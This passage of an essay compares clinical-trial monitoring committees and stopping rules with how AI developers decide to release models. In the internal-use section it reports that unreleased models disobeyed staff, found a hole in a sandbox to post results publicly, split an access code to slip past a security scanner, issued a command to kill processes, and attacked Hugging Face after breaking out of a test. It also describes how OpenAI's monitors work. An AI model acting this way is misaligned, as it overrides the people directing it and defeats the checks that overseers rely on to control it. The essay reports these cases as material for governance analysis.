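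The committee reviewed deaths every month and other outcomes every quarter (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2006). A month before the trial ended, it told Pfizer there was no reason to stop (Medical Xpress, *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs*, 2007). *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) gives the timetable of the final days. On Thursday 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important advances in heart disease for decades. On Friday evening, the committee called to recommend stopping the trial, with 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 without it. Pfizer's leaders discussed the results at 8 a.m. on Saturday and decided within three hours to stop. That night, Pfizer announced that it had ended all trials of the drug and the whole development programme (Pfizer, 2006).

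With 133 deaths split 82 to 51, the z-score is about 2.7. That would be too low to stop a trial early for benefit under the Haybittle-Peto rule, which requires a z-score of 3, but stopping for harm requires less evidence.

Pfizer followed the advice, but it had little to gain by refusing. No regulator was likely to approve a heart drug that raised the death rate, and every further death would have added to the company's legal risk. The committee mattered because it told Pfizer something the company did not know. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the results by arm, and the chairman of the trial's steering committee called the news "totally unexpected". Without a long trial, the harm might have stayed hidden after the drug went on sale, because doctors would have given it to people already likely to have heart attacks.

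Monitoring committees sometimes split over whether to stop part of a trial, as happened in ALLHAT, a large US trial of blood-pressure drugs. Patients taking doxazosin had 25% more cardiovascular events than those on an older drug, but the trial was unlikely to find a difference in its primary endpoint. A special review group settled the matter by recommending that the doxazosin arm end early.

### Changing a rule before and after seeing the data

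In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech changed a published stopping plan during a trial. The FDA had said it would consider a COVID-19 vaccine with an efficacy of at least 50%, which means half as many cases among vaccinated people as in a placebo group of equal size. The companies had planned interim analyses after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final analysis after 164. According to Science, the vaccine needed an efficacy of 76.9% to succeed at the first interim analysis, or 6 cases in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group, and 58.8% at the fourth.

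Some outside scientists thought 32 cases were too few for a first analysis, and the FDA strongly recommended a later one. Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's chief executive, had defended the early analysis, arguing that cases might come slowly and that, if the vaccine worked, months of waiting would lead to avoidable deaths. By mid-October, cases in the trial were rising from one or two a day to ten or more, so the trial would reach 62 cases soon after it reached 32. The companies then asked the FDA to let them drop the first analysis.

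Until the FDA agreed, the old protocol applied, and a 32nd confirmed case would have obliged the companies to analyse the data and report to the agency. Securities law might have forced them to publish the result too. They avoided this by storing nasal swabs from participants with symptoms without testing them, since a case counted only once a test confirmed it. The FDA approved the change on 3 November. The companies then tested the stored swabs, and on 8 November the committee reviewed 94 cases. The next day Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced an efficacy above 90%, posted the new protocol and disclosed that they had dropped the 32-case analysis. With groups of equal size, that efficacy means at most eight of the 94 cases were in vaccinated people, a result that would have passed any of the usual boundaries.

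The approval came on the day of the US presidential election, and Donald Trump accused the company, the FDA and the Democrats of holding back the news. Science found no evidence for this, and both companies denied it. The dispute resumed when the House Judiciary Committee (2025) wrote to Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist. The letter cited information from the drug company GSK that Dormitzer had said senior Pfizer researchers deliberately slowed the tests until after the election. Dormitzer called this a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025).

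The accusation is second-hand, and the person it relies on has rejected it. The untested swabs don't show whether it is true, since the companies would have had to store them whatever their motive. An earlier result could not have brought the vaccine to the public before the election, because a separate FDA rule required about two months of safety data after the second dose, which the companies could not have until late November.

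The change was acceptable because the companies did not know which arm was ahead and the new plan required more evidence than the old one. The written rule bound the companies, because they could not drop the 32-case analysis without the FDA's consent. But they could delay that analysis by choosing when to test the swabs.

The FDA is much stricter about a change when someone involved in it has seen the results. At the agency's 2001 meeting, the FDA's Jay Siegel described the case of HA-1A, an antibody for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company's head of research had sat in on the monitoring committee's closed session and seen interim results based on two-thirds of the data. The committee's chair was also president of the firm the company paid to prepare the reports. The company then sent the FDA a new analysis plan and said it had not seen the data. The plan moved the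 main comparison of deaths from 28 days to 14 and changed which groups of patients counted.

The published trial of HA-1A reported a p-value of 0.012 for deaths. The FDA reanalysed the data, following the original plan as closely as its vague parts allowed, and got 0.6. A weaker regulator might have accepted the published result, but the FDA did not approve the drug and asked for a second trial, which stopped early with a trend towards more deaths on HA-1A.

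Siegel's next example involved people with no obvious wish to deceive. A government-funded trial was testing a clot-dissolving drug for stroke, with patients' neurological condition after 24 hours as the primary endpoint. With about three-quarters of the data in, the steering committee proposed changing the primary endpoint to disability after 90 days. The change was sensible because disability matters more to patients and the FDA preferred it as a basis for approval. However, the trial's statistician had seen the interim results and had joined the discussions. The FDA refused, and told the investigators to finish the trial as planned and start another with the new endpoint. Both trials succeeded. The interim results had been stronger for disability, so the switch would have helped the trial succeed, whatever the motive.

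### A committee corrects a sponsor in public

The NIH, not AstraZeneca, appointed the committee that oversaw the company's US COVID-19 vaccine trial. Its 11 statisticians, doctors and ethicists oversaw the main vaccine trials that the government supported. Their disagreement with AstraZeneca became public in March 2021. *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a Washington Post report reprinted by The Nation Thailand, describes how it arose.

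The committee first saw an efficacy of 79%, from data up to 17 February, and considered it unstable because many possible cases still needed review. With data up to 16 March, efficacy was 75%, and 33 unresolved cases could have lowered it to 69%. The committee agreed to release the data to the company but strongly recommended that it resolve those cases first.

On 22 March, AstraZeneca announced 79% efficacy in *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021). That night the monitoring committee wrote to the company and to government officials that the data were "outdated and potentially misleading". The next day the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, publicly asked AstraZeneca to release up-to-date figures, as Time reported. AstraZeneca published its full analysis two days later. Efficacy was 76%, based on 190 cases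 among 32,449 participants, according to the University of Oxford (2021), which had developed the vaccine with the company.

AstraZeneca's executives felt ambushed. BloombergQuint reports that nobody had raised the concerns with them before the letter arrived. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers at Oxford, called the committee's conduct "extraordinary behavior". The final figure was closer to the company's 79% than to the 69% the committee had feared, and it still showed that the vaccine worked. But the committee had told the company that the older figure was unreliable, and the company had published it without the newer one.

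Publicity constrained the sponsor in this case. The press obtained the committee's letter within a day, and the government institute that had helped run the trial took the committee's side. A committee that a company appoints and pays usually has no such support, and its charter normally keeps its dealings with the sponsor confidential. DeMets, who had served on monitoring committees for nearly half a century, told the newspaper that committees very rarely challenged a news release.

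### A trial that ended to save money

A sponsor can also end a trial that its committee has no reason to stop. CONVINCE compared a slow-release form of verapamil with two older, cheaper blood-pressure drugs in 16,602 patients. Its designers planned to record about 2,000 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, enough to show whether verapamil was as good as the older drugs. The sponsor, Pharmacia, closed the trial two years early for commercial reasons, without knowing which treatment was doing better.

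Henry Black and the other investigators published the incomplete results in *JAMA* in 2003. There were 364 events on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs, together little more than a third of the planned number. The risk on verapamil could have been anywhere from 12% lower to 18% higher, a range too wide to show that the drugs were equivalent. In an editorial in the same journal, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie called the decision to stop the trial early a broken pact with researchers and patients.

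None of the usual constraints could keep the trial going. A stopping boundary limits when a sponsor may claim success, but it does not oblige anyone to keep paying for a trial. An ethics board can stop a trial but cannot require a sponsor to continue one. The participants had accepted the risks and inconvenience of a trial that could no longer answer its question, and the only sanction was criticism afterward.

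### Aducanumab: stopped, revived and approved

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. After an early trial showed that it cleared amyloid and suggested that it slowed patients' decline, Biogen went straight to Phase III. According to *First causally effective drug against Alzheimer’s?*, the company could skip Phase II because the FDA had put the drug on a fast track. Biogen therefore began its largest trials without the study that would normally have settled the dose, and the dose later became the centre of the dispute.

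The two Phase III trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, were almost identical. Each randomised about 1,650 patients with early Alzheimer's to placebo, a low dose or a high dose for 18 months. The primary endpoint was a dementia score from 0 to 18, with higher scores for worse symptoms. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that the futility analysis was pre-specified and pooled the data from both trials. In March 2019 the analysis predicted failure, and Biogen stopped both trials.

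In October 2019 Biogen announced that the high dose in EMERGE had met the primary endpoint once data that came in after the cut-off for that analysis were included. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* gives the average worsening as 1.35 points on the high dose and 1.74 on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points, or 22%. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* reports that patients on the high dose in ENGAGE did slightly worse than those on placebo.

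Biogen argued that too few patients in ENGAGE had received enough of the drug. It had amended the protocol during the trials so that carriers of a gene that raises the risk of brain swelling could also receive the full high dose. Patients who had stopped because of swelling could restart and work up to that dose. ENGAGE had recruited earlier, so fewer of its patients benefited from the changes. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that 22% of patients reached full dosing in ENGAGE and 29% in EMERGE. Supporters could add that the futility analysis had been misleading because it pooled the two trials. Pooling assumes that the drug works about equally well in both, so weak results in one lowered the forecast for the other. The drug also clearly reduced amyloid in both trials, and patients had few other treatments.

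Critics replied that Biogen had found this explanation after seeing the results. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* argues that such after-the-fact analyses should be used to suggest hypotheses, not to decide whether a drug works. The benefit was small and had to be weighed against the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. One success in two trials is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a drug does nothing, there is still about a 5% chance that at least one of the two will significantly favour it.

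In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against Biogen's drug and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. The agency still approved it in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the fall in amyloid. CAST and the torcetrapib trial are strong reasons for caution about such measures, since in both the indirect measure improved while more patients died. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval, and the FDA's acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation of contacts between Biogen and agency staff.

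Biogen's theory about the dose was plausible. A similar antibody, lecanemab, later slowed decline by 27% in a trial that met its pre-specified endpoint, so removing amyloid can help to some extent. But that does not show aducanumab worked, and only a new trial could have tested the theory. The FDA required one, called ENVISION, but it ended without an answer because Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024. The company cited other priorities and denied any concern about safety or efficacy, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

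The futility rule stopped the trials, but Biogen could still reanalyse its data and apply for approval, as any sponsor may. The regulator, which had held firm over HA-1A, was flexible this time. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had the greatest effect. In April 2022 it limited coverage of the drug to patients in randomised trials, which put it out of reach of most of the people Biogen had hoped to treat. Regulators in Europe and Japan had already declined to approve it.

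### Switched endpoints and missing results

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often sponsors break the rules, because reporters and historians pick the dramatic ones. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against their registry entries or protocols. Its results, published in 2019, show that the papers correctly reported an average of 76% of prespecified primary endpoints and 55% of secondary ones. They also added an average of more than five new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

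The COMPare team found errors that needed correcting in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journal about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, with individual journals publishing anywhere from none to all of those they received. Some editors objected that a registry entry is a crude summary of a trial's full plan, and a pre-trial protocol was publicly available for only 29 of the 67 trials. But the journals had all endorsed the guideline that asks authors to declare changes from the plan. Few readers compare a paper with its registry entry, and these journals often declined to act on the errors the team reported.

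Leaving a trial unpublished is simpler still. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical literature. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, the companies had left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive. The FDA had the full record, but it was deciding whether to approve the drugs and did not correct the journals.

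US law requires sponsors of most drug trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had met this deadline for 41% of 4,209 trials and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, probably because they have staff to post results and more to lose with the regulator. Sponsors missed the deadline for most trials because nobody enforced it. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any at the time of the study.

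No comparable count exists of how often sponsors reject their committee's advice, only the impressions that members gave in CTTI's survey. Some protocols require sponsors to document a refusal. In a Dutch trial in teenagers with inflammatory bowel disease, described in *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, a sponsor that does not fully follow the committee's advice must send it to the ethics committee and explain why.

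*Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, another Dutch protocol, adds numerical limits for stopping a bowel cancer trial. It calls for ending the trial after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of the experimental group complete their surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the other group. The steering committee still makes the final decision, but it must tell the ethics committee if it departs from the monitoring committee's advice. If ethics committees published these notices, researchers could count how often steering committees reject such advice.

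## Who inside an AI company decides to widen access to a model?

In most cases the chief executive decides, alone or with one senior colleague, after hearing from staff. Drug sponsors also make the final decisions about their own trials, but they know that regulators and ethics boards may later read an outside committee's advice. AI companies get most of their advice from their own employees, and their procedures do not require them to publish advice they reject.

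### Anthropic: the chief executive and one officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who puts the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and interprets it in unclear cases. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and receives staff reports that the company has broken it.

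Anthropic committed to creating the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. Co-founders with shares in the company have held both this post and that of chief executive. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, was made Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

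The chief executive and the officer base their decision on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards against them, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Specialist staff write a draft, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The two then approve the report and decide on any plans that depend on it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board.

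Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks, so a model can be released and succeeded by another between two reports. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. But the policy requires only the officer's approval, and the board and the Trust do not have to see that analysis before the release.

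The chief executive and the officer cannot approve a Risk Report on their own if what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve it. In such an analysis, Anthropic might conclude that its model could help people build weapons, but that holding it back would make the world little safer because rivals' models already give nearly the same help.

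This check is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure can often find a rival to point to. It is also fairly easy to avoid, because the executives who want to go ahead oversee the report and may sincerely see the comparison as a supporting point rather than a major one. The policy names nobody else to judge how much the comparison mattered.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Trust to give people with no financial stake in the company some control over it. In 2023 the company said the Trust would have five members, who would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and the plan was for that share to grow to a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

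In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust new powers to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026, version history). The board must also consult the Trust before changing the policy.

The trustees cannot veto an ordinary release. If they thought the executives were taking too much risk, they could ask for an outside review, raise the matter with the board, or eventually use their votes to replace directors. That last option may be a strong threat, but it is a slow response to a model that is about to launch. A trial's data monitoring committee has no veto either, but it gives its advice while the sponsor can still act on it.

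### When outsiders must review the decision

Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version has significant omissions. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Omissions count as significant if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are significant.

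Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable, and the threshold concerns AI research rather than other dangers. Under the current policy, the hacking ability that kept Mythos Preview from the public would not by itself have required an outside review, however much of the report Anthropic withheld. The Trust's right to ask for a review is therefore important, because it does not depend on the executives' view of the model.

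Under Anthropic's rules, reviewers, their managers and their organisation may have no financial interest in the company, and none of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out organisations that depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. It must consult the board about its choice and get the Trust's approval. Here Anthropic goes further than most drug sponsors, who usually choose the members of a monitoring committee themselves.

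The reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though the company may divide the sections among several of them. They publish their judgment of the evidence, including any disagreement and whether the omissions from the public version were reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, whereas a monitoring committee normally cannot publish so freely.

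However, the outside review comes after the executives have decided. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The public may therefore read an outside judgment about five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. It describes the practice as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

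About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. After the policy's first year, the company reviewed itself and published several lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk. One round of tests had finished three days late. More worryingly, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

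### OpenAI: advice before the decision

OpenAI's procedure is closer to that of a clinical trial, because a standing group gives formal advice before the company decides. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework from April 2025, calls it the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints senior safety staff to the group for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

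Before OpenAI releases a major model, staff run automated tests and send the group a report on the model's dangerous abilities. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write another report on the safeguards. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. FDA gives monitoring committees no comparable instruction to limit disruption to the sponsor.

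Leadership then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The group has the final say only on whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process. The committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or require a different one. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. These powers are formally greater than those of a clinical trial's monitoring committee. But the framework does not require the committee to approve each release, so a release can go ahead unless the committee or the board objects.

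In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document leaves the release procedure unchanged and refers readers to the older framework's appendix for details. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing risk in the EU. It also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A clinical trial's charter also states in advance what would change the plan, but an outside committee monitors for those conditions. OpenAI does this monitoring itself and "may" ask outside experts for their views.

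OpenAI and Anthropic also treat competition differently. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those Anthropic sets for its marginal risk argument, but OpenAI's leadership can apply them without the board's approval.

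The Safety Advisory Group depends on the staff who write its reports, and how their work is organised is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers. That may work well if someone also looks at how the dangers combine.

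### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is the best public example of these powers in use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, "Critical" being the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet new security requirements.

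On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI slowed development as well as release.

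The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and it planned to extend that access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general release had begun by 8 September, when Fortune (2026) reported on it.

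OpenAI therefore delayed a valuable product and announced the delay itself, which counts in favour of its internal procedure. But it did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee in any of these three posts. The group may have recommended the release, asked for more evidence first or played no part, since leadership is free to act without it. Outsiders cannot tell which, and OpenAI has not promised to let them find out. The FDA, by contrast, can ask for the minutes of a monitoring committee's closed sessions after a trial ends.

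### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other developers' 2025 frameworks gave fewer details about who decides. Google DeepMind's framework left decisions to "corporate governance bodies", and its February version listed three internal councils as examples. When a model reached one of the company's capability thresholds, the appropriate body had to judge the written argument for the model's safety adequate before general release. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

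At Meta, product and research teams reviewed the remaining risk, and an unnamed "leadership team" could then approve the release, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, planned to make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers but did not say who would approve a release. Companies often revise these policies, and Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026. An outsider reading the 2025 versions could not have named the person who made the decision at any of the three companies.

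### How these bodies differ from a monitoring committee

The closest equivalents to a monitoring committee are Anthropic's Trust and the two bodies at OpenAI:

| | Trial DMC | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Usually the sponsor | The trustees, after Anthropic picked the first ones | OpenAI's leadership | The board |
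| Shares in the company | No continuing financial ties | None | No rule in the framework | No rule in the framework |
| What it sees | Results by treatment arm | Risk Reports, internal criticism, briefings | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Whatever it asks leadership for |
| When it sees this | Before the sponsor | Usually after the executives decide | Before leadership decides | No fixed time |
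| Power over a release or trial | Recommends | Approves only marginal risk cases | Recommends | Can review; the board can reverse |
| Is its advice public? | Rarely, but regulators can obtain it | No requirement | No requirement; staff can ask for a summary | No requirement |

The Safety Advisory Group is the closest of the three to a monitoring committee in its timing and task, but it is also the least independent. Its members work for the people they advise, who can decline to reappoint them after a year. OpenAI also pays many of its staff partly in shares, so a member who recommends a long delay may reduce the value of their own pay. Anthropic's trustees would meet the FDA's standard on financial ties, but they normally receive the evidence only after the executives have acted on it.

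These bodies know nothing about the model that the developer does not already know. Pfizer, which could not see the results for each arm of its trial, learned from its committee that torcetrapib was killing patients. At an AI company, the staff who build and test the model see the results first and write the reports that the advisers and directors depend on. An adviser can criticise the staff's reasoning or ask for another test, but may never hear about a worrying result left out of the reports.

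Insiders also have an advantage over a monitoring committee because they can watch a model closely every day. OpenAI's advisers and engineers could move from a first warning about Astra to new security controls within hours, whereas a committee of outside experts might need days just to meet. The urgency of some AI risks is a good reason to have an internal group, but it isn't a reason for OpenAI to keep the group's advice private after the decision.

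### Internal use

Staff usually get a model before anyone else, and this is the stage outsiders see least. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in isolated computer environments and release to customers. A powerful model can do damage at this stage too, because its developer may connect it to sensitive systems and to the internet.

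OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes two incidents from staff use of an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. In the first, staff told the model to post the results of a test only to Slack, the company's internal message service. The test came with instructions to post results on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block such access, and then uploaded the results. In the second, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access code, so the model split the code into two pieces that the scanner would not recognise and rejoined them later.

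OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than one action at a time. It then decided, again on its own, to restore limited access. OpenAI argues that limited use exposed problems its earlier tests had missed, while that use was still easy to stop. This is a good argument, and Phase I trials are justified in much the same way.

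In a Phase I trial, FDA and an ethics board can read the rules for judging harm before anyone takes the drug. OpenAI, by contrast, replayed a small set of past sessions with its new monitor in place and judged for itself that the misbehaviour the monitor still missed was minor. One example was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, but someone else might have rated it as more serious.

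That summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. The internal procedure failed at an early step. A company that misjudges a model's abilities may not apply the checks that would have corrected the mistake.

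OpenAI has since adopted a much firmer rule for training and testing its strongest models. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and send anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security limit, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The rule works much like a stopping boundary for harm, since OpenAI wrote it in advance and uncertainty counts in favour of stopping. But it applies to a single piece of work, and OpenAI's own employees respond to the alarm.

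The companies' publication duties are also narrower for internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents used only by staff if those agents substantially advance what AI can do. Its May 2026 legal framework covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model poses significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, either by acting against the company's intentions or by automating research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies.

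Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses such risks. Staff are already using the model by then, whereas the FDA's 30-day review comes before the first volunteer takes a drug.

Some employees think these internal checks are no longer enough. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November that many staff at the two companies doubted their strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

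The sources were anonymous, and even two dozen people cannot show how common these doubts are at companies of this size. Worried staff also have more reason to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI described the same kind of trouble in its own accounts from July and August, so the report is credible at least about that company.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company said who would make such a decision or what evidence would lead to it.

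Apart from executives and advisers, only employees regularly see much of the evidence at this stage. Anthropic gives at least 200 of them the complete Risk Report, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI lets staff ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. These rights help someone who thinks the company broke its own rules much more than someone who thinks it followed them and made the wrong decision, because the rules leave that decision to the executives.

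According to Mills, both companies are also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, though not from a model that escapes during testing. Outsiders would also know less, since the companies publish most of their safety evidence when they release a model to customers.

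## Are the criteria for an AI release fixed in advance?

The criteria for an AI release are only partly fixed in advance. Before testing a model, AI developers publish dated documents listing the dangerous abilities that worry them. But they choose the tests themselves, decide how much each one counts after seeing the results, and can reword a threshold between releases. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold a model back whenever its safeguards were not good enough.

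### If-then commitments

Safety frameworks grew out of the if-then commitment. If a model can do something dangerous, the developer must delay training or release until certain safeguards are in place. The commitment specifies a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard. A two-stage cancer trial is similar in that it stops early if too few patients respond.

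Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, developed the idea with the testing organisation METR in 2023, and Anthropic published its first such policy that September. GovAI notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

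The 2023 policy also specified tests in advance, called for a new round every three months, and required a sixfold safety margin so that a model could grow considerably before it became dangerous. Anthropic dropped most of this in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. From then on, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold.

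Setting criteria in advance is harder for AI releases than for clinical trials. A blood-pressure reading means the same thing throughout a trial, but a test written for 2023 models may be useless for assessing 2026 models. However, a developer only has to settle a test before the model under review takes it. Anthropic could write new tests for every model and still give an outsider the pass marks beforehand.

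### One threshold, from policy to release

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons shows how the parts fit together. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against this threshold in 2026, some of the tests had numerical benchmarks:

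| Test | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design RNA sequences with a desired property | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Passed; one of eight attempts beat the best human |
| Predict the properties of other RNA sequences | The same | Passed, and also beat the 90th percentile |
| Predict which altered virus shells will assemble, by reasoning alone | Average better than a standard protein model | Passed |

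Mythos 5 passed all three tests, but this did not mean it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic treats these tests as early warnings, since a model could do well on them and still be unable to help much with a weapon. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten the benchmark on the virus test, so Anthropic could no longer learn much from a pass about whether a new model was more dangerous.

Anthropic handled one detail as a careful trial sponsor would. Its staff had found two new ways to score the RNA tests, both of which distinguished better between recent models. They reported the new scores but kept the benchmarks on the old ones, as in earlier system cards, so they could not choose whichever score was more convenient.

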